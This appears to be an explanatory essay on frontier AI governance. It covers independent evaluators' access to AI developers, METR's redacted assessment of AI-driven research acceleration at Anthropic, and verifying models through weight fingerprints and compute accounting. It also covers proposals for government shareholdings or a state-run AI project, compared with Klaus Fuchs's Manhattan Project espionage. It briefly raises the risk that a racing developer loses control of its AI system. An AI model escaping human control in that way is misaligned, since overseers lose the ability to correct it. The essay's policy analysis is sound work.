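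Each safeguard weakens the inspection. Staff will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is listening, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews. Banning evaluators from working at two developers prevents useful comparisons and further limits the small number of people with the skills for the job. Requiring evaluators to use company computers is a better compromise because it keeps files inside the developer's network, although it may also let the developer see what they are reading.

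Redaction causes the sharpest conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an arrangement made before the September pledge. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounted for most of the change.

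Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing the causes could show other developers how to go faster.

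His reason is serious, since a method that doubles the speed of research would be among the most valuable secrets a developer could hold, but it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, and METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The disclosure was still worth having, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's word for the acceleration.

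### Reassuring rivals without teaching them

The same method could in principle reassure a foreign rival. An inspector would see the details but pass on only conclusions, such as what a model can do, what the developer is using it for and which precautions are in place. Two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried a mild version in August 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes. Each relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, but neither had to show the other how it trained its models.

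Conclusions alone can also frighten people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, observes that the findings led many readers to expect fully automated AI research sooner. A rival government could draw the same conclusion, and sabotage becomes more attractive to a rival that thinks the leader is more likely to become dominant. Bostrom warns that openness about capabilities also makes nationalisation by the developer's own government more likely, because it shows officials when and where to step in. To reassure anyone, a developer would have to disclose the limits it has accepted as well as the abilities it has gained, and a rival would want proof of both.

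The rival would first need to know that inspectors had examined the right model. A developer can prove this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the weights but reveals nothing useful about them. An inspector can later recompute the code and check whether it matches.

Proving that there is no second, hidden model is harder. Inspectors could compare the available computing power with the work the developer declares. A site with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared training, research and customer traffic account for 50 million, the developer has to explain the other 22 million. This works only if the inspectors can trust the meters and know about every large site.

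Some promises about conduct are much easier to check than others. A promise to stop large training runs is among the easier ones, because such a run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. To check a promise that people will keep directing the research, inspectors would have to read internal records and judge who made the decisions, which raises the problem of access again.

The test results also have to be informative about more than the test itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that this is very difficult to ensure. A clean result might therefore persuade a customer but not a military's general staff.

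Finally, the rival has to trust the inspector. China would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit that Anthropic chose and can ask to leave. It would want its own inspectors, whom the United States would regard as spies. The two countries could instead agree on sealed software that runs inside the data centre, performs tests both sides have examined and reports only whether the developer passed. A yes-or-no answer would reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods, but each side would still have to make sure the other had not tampered with the software or the chips running it.

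## Government takeover: proposals for a state-run project

Outside evaluators can only report on a developer. Some people want the government to be able to give it orders, or to own the leading project outright. Nationalisation means government ownership or direct control of a developer. In its "soft" form, the company stays private and the government controls it through contracts, rules or shareholdings. Supporters argue that only a state can protect transformative AI from other states. In exchange for that protection, the developer would lose some or all of its freedom to make its own decisions.

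### From promises to ownership

The lightest form of control is a voluntary commitment by the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify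 these steps" in law as the technology changes. All four steps concern how models behave, and none addresses espionage.

Contracts would give the government more influence over AI developers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The companies would have kept their models, so the plan was milder than the government laboratory its name suggests. Two years later there is no public sign that Congress has funded such a programme. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, also invoked the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific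 research at the national laboratories and doesn't take over any developer.

The government has come closer to taking shares in AI developers. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested to Trump that year that OpenAI could give the government shares. By July 2026 OpenAI was reportedly offering 5 per cent, worth about $43 billion. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Altman wants every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress.

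On 28 September TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalise the leading developers, and he said no. When asked about taking shares instead, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, although he admits that it became notorious for delays and overspending. The partners would jointly fund data centres on American soil, under American security, and Washington would make the main decisions. They would begin with one pilot model. If that went well, chipmakers would sell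 their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers could then join or settle for smaller models, so participation might not stay voluntary.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts something closer to a single national project in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to take charge by about 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. The companies might still take part as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling for the public to seize the developers without paying their owners.

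| Form of control | Proposal | What the developer would keep | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | White House accord | Ownership and every decision | Signed |
| Contracts | The commission's programme | Ownership and most decisions | No sign of funding |
| Shareholding | OpenAI's 5 per cent | Most of the ownership; decisions, unless the shares carry a veto | No known deal |
| Allied partnership | Belfield | Ownership, but perhaps not the newest chips | Not adopted |
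| Single national project | Aschenbrenner | A contractor's role | Not adopted |
| Seizure | Ackerman | Nothing | Not adopted |

The administration is moving towards the options at the top of the table. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach, and Trump called it "self-policing". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

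### Why people want control

Most supporters of public shareholdings in AI companies want to share wealth. In June Trump said that giving the public a piece of the companies "would be a beautiful thing". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest companies, payable in shares, while people in the industry talked of stakes between 1 and 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Neither the tax nor the smaller stakes were designed to keep a model from being stolen.

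A stake designed for income would do little for security. The Intel shares came without board seats, and a passive owner of 5 per cent has no say over who can copy the weights. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, which isn't an ordinary shareholding, lets officials veto plant closures and other major decisions. A government worried about theft would want a similar veto over decisions such as moving weights to a foreign data centre. OpenAI's offer, as reported, doesn't include such a veto.

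Owning shares in AI companies could make the government a worse guardian. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which gives officials a financial reason to help the company grow. Critics cited in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) object that the state would be regulating companies it partly owned. Officials might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if the announcement would reduce the value of the public's shares by billions. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, every order against Anthropic would also look like help for OpenAI.

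The companies have their own reasons to want the government involved. According to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*, OpenAI's offer was partly meant to ease tension with the administration. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp argues developers want the state to shield them from lawsuits over copyright and other liabilities. Karp runs Palantir, a defence software company that sells to the same government, so he isn't a neutral observer.

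Ackerman wants democratic control of the technology. He considers it a question of sovereignty whether a few executives should hold something they say might kill everyone, and he would use the Defense Production Act to take it from them. His complaint about unaccountable power is serious, and a shareholding wouldn't address it. But the Act's priority orders fall far short of ownership, and the Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions. Seizing them would also hurt ordinary savers, since technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index.

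In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both government shareholdings, which he treats as soft nationalisation, and outright ownership, which he treats as the hard kind. He argues that both would lead officials to choose which companies and technical methods deserve support. Competing companies try many approaches, most of which fail, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will work. Thierer would address the public's worries through broad taxes and general regulation. His proposal is a good answer to people who want to share the wealth, because a tax can raise the same money without giving politicians a say in research. It is less convincing on espionage, where the Institute for Progress's point that companies underspend on security still applies.

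### What a state can add

Aschenbrenner's case for government control relies heavily on the threat of espionage. He thinks no start-up can defend itself against the intelligence services of a major power, and he finds it absurd that a country would leave something as important as superintelligence to a start-up. RAND's view that SL5 would probably require government help supports his first point.

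Some of that help is hard to buy. An intelligence agency can intercept a rival's messages and learn which employees the rival's spies are trying to recruit. A company usually sees only its own logs, and Google's logs recorded Linwei Ding's copying for months before anyone checked them. The state can also put air defences around a data centre and demand far more private information from staff than an employer could. Belfield points out that an American company can't reject applicants for being foreign citizens unless the government requires it to.

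However, none of this protection depends on who owns the developer. Lockheed Martin has built secret aircraft for decades as a private company, with cleared staff and government inspectors. Under the Institute for Progress's proposed security sprint, the government would own only the best-protected data centres. A state could offer the same protection to five developers, though it would have to persuade or compel all of them to accept the restrictions.

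Merging the developers is a separate step, and the security argument for it is that a thief would have fewer targets. Suppose five companies have similar models and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its model to a spy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 67 per cent. A single project would be safer even if rivals concentrated on it and doubled its risk to 40 per cent. But a successful thief would get the best work of all five companies. Merging would also make sabotage easier, because an attacker who wants to stop American progress would have to disable only one project instead of five companies.

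Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these considerations in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) and conclude that the net effect on security is unclear. Concentrating defences helps, but a national project would also signal to China that the prize is worth a much larger effort. A single project with everything in it would be an obvious target for one of the few top-priority operations that RAND thinks a leading state can run.

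### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

The wartime Manhattan Project had most of the protection that a state-run AI project would have. The US Army ran it, and the scientists who designed the bomb lived at Los Alamos, a closed site in the New Mexico mountains where censors read their mail. Most workers elsewhere knew only their own task. Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little about the project, but the Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned how to build the bomb.

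Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis and become a British citizen. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on the British bomb project. When he joined the American project at the end of 1943, the Americans relied on British vetting. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb that included the dimensions of its main parts.

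The Soviets had other sources besides him. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, independently gave Soviet agents information about implosion, so Moscow could check the two men's accounts against each other. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched moulds for the explosives. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, got an army job monitoring radiation at two of the project's other sites.

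Some American facilities today accept only people born in the country. That rule would have kept Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but not Hall, Greenglass or Koval, who were all born in the United States. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor. A good investigation of the three American-born spies' politics and contacts might have kept them out.

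Compartmentalisation was weakest at Los Alamos, where the secrets were most valuable. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss problems across teams, because they couldn't design the bomb otherwise. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how freely their researchers may share algorithmic insights. In 1949, American codebreakers identified the spy Klaus Fuchs from Soviet cables, which no private company could have done. By then the Soviet Union already had the design.

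Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. In 1951, a congressional committee put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates one to two years. Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical, pointing out that uranium was scarce in the Soviet Union and that producing enough plutonium took longer than designing the weapon. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, also distrusted the stolen material and used much of it to check his own scientists' work. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. Two years later, the Soviets tested their own lighter and more powerful design. That gap fits Holloway's estimate, although by then they had also learned from building the copy.

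The American lead lasted about four years from the first test. If Holloway is right, it would have lasted five or six without espionage, so the spies shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Secrecy failed to protect the design, but the United States still had a useful lead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stolen algorithmic insights are similar, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. Leads are also much shorter in AI, so a loss of one to two years would wipe out a seven-month lead.

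The government couldn't hide a state-run AI project the way it hid Los Alamos. Everyone knows which companies lead the field, many of their researchers are public figures, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is visible to satellites. The government would also be taking over companies that already have investors, competitors and millions of customers, whereas there was no private bomb industry in 1942. A takeover might drive away staff who could earn more elsewhere or who don't want to work for the military.

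Another difficulty is that people outside the government would want to use the model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful system that anyone can use and improve. A government keeps its bombs to itself, but if it owned the best AI model, it would have to decide which companies, hospitals and allies could use it, or forgo most of the economic benefit.

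The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on winning an AI race might find it just as hard to stop if it learned that no rival was close.

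### How it would look from Beijing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Supporters of a national project usually argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but this also gives China a reason to stop the project by preventive sabotage or war, much as MAIM predicts. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system.

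Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *p* is the chance that its rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 4*p* + 1 on average, which is always more than restraint.

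The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about that number. He thinks a democratic victory would be safe enough to be worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman think war and loss of control make even an uncontested win worse than restraint. Nobody can measure the number in advance, but whatever it is, publicly announcing a new Manhattan Project would lower China's estimate of *p* and so make China more likely to race.

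Belfield hopes that including allies would make an American project less alarming. He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to intensify a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
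| Unlikely to cause a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they favour his own proposal. He argues that a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to cooperate. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how large it was, and they could pass some of that information to rivals. He seems right that secrecy would be harder, but the partnership might not reassure China, because its likely members include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Washington would still make the decisions.

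Belfield accepts that more partners would mean more opportunities for spies, and he says the case of Fuchs still worries people in this debate. But an American project would need allies anyway, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make the machines and chips it would depend on.

### Who could say no

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. She thinks the comparison shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. This is an argument for limiting Altman and Dario Amodei, but it applies at least as strongly to a state-run project, which would put the most powerful AI under the same president who controls the nuclear arsenal.

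Aschenbrenner finds the prospect of a company's chief executive controlling transformative AI more frightening than government control, since the government at least has a constitution, courts, elections and officers who can refuse an illegal order. These institutions have survived for more than two centuries. But they can't restrain what is hidden from them. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid its purpose from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Belfield adds that secrecy led to poor decisions during the Cold War, when American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. He recommends protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

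Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, more people outside the government can use systems nearly as good as the best, and no one group controls them all. When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, the Pentagon soon found more compliant suppliers, so competition doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But Anthropic could at least refuse in public and take the government to court. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, the disagreement would have been internal. Officials who objected could have resigned, but the model would have stayed in use.
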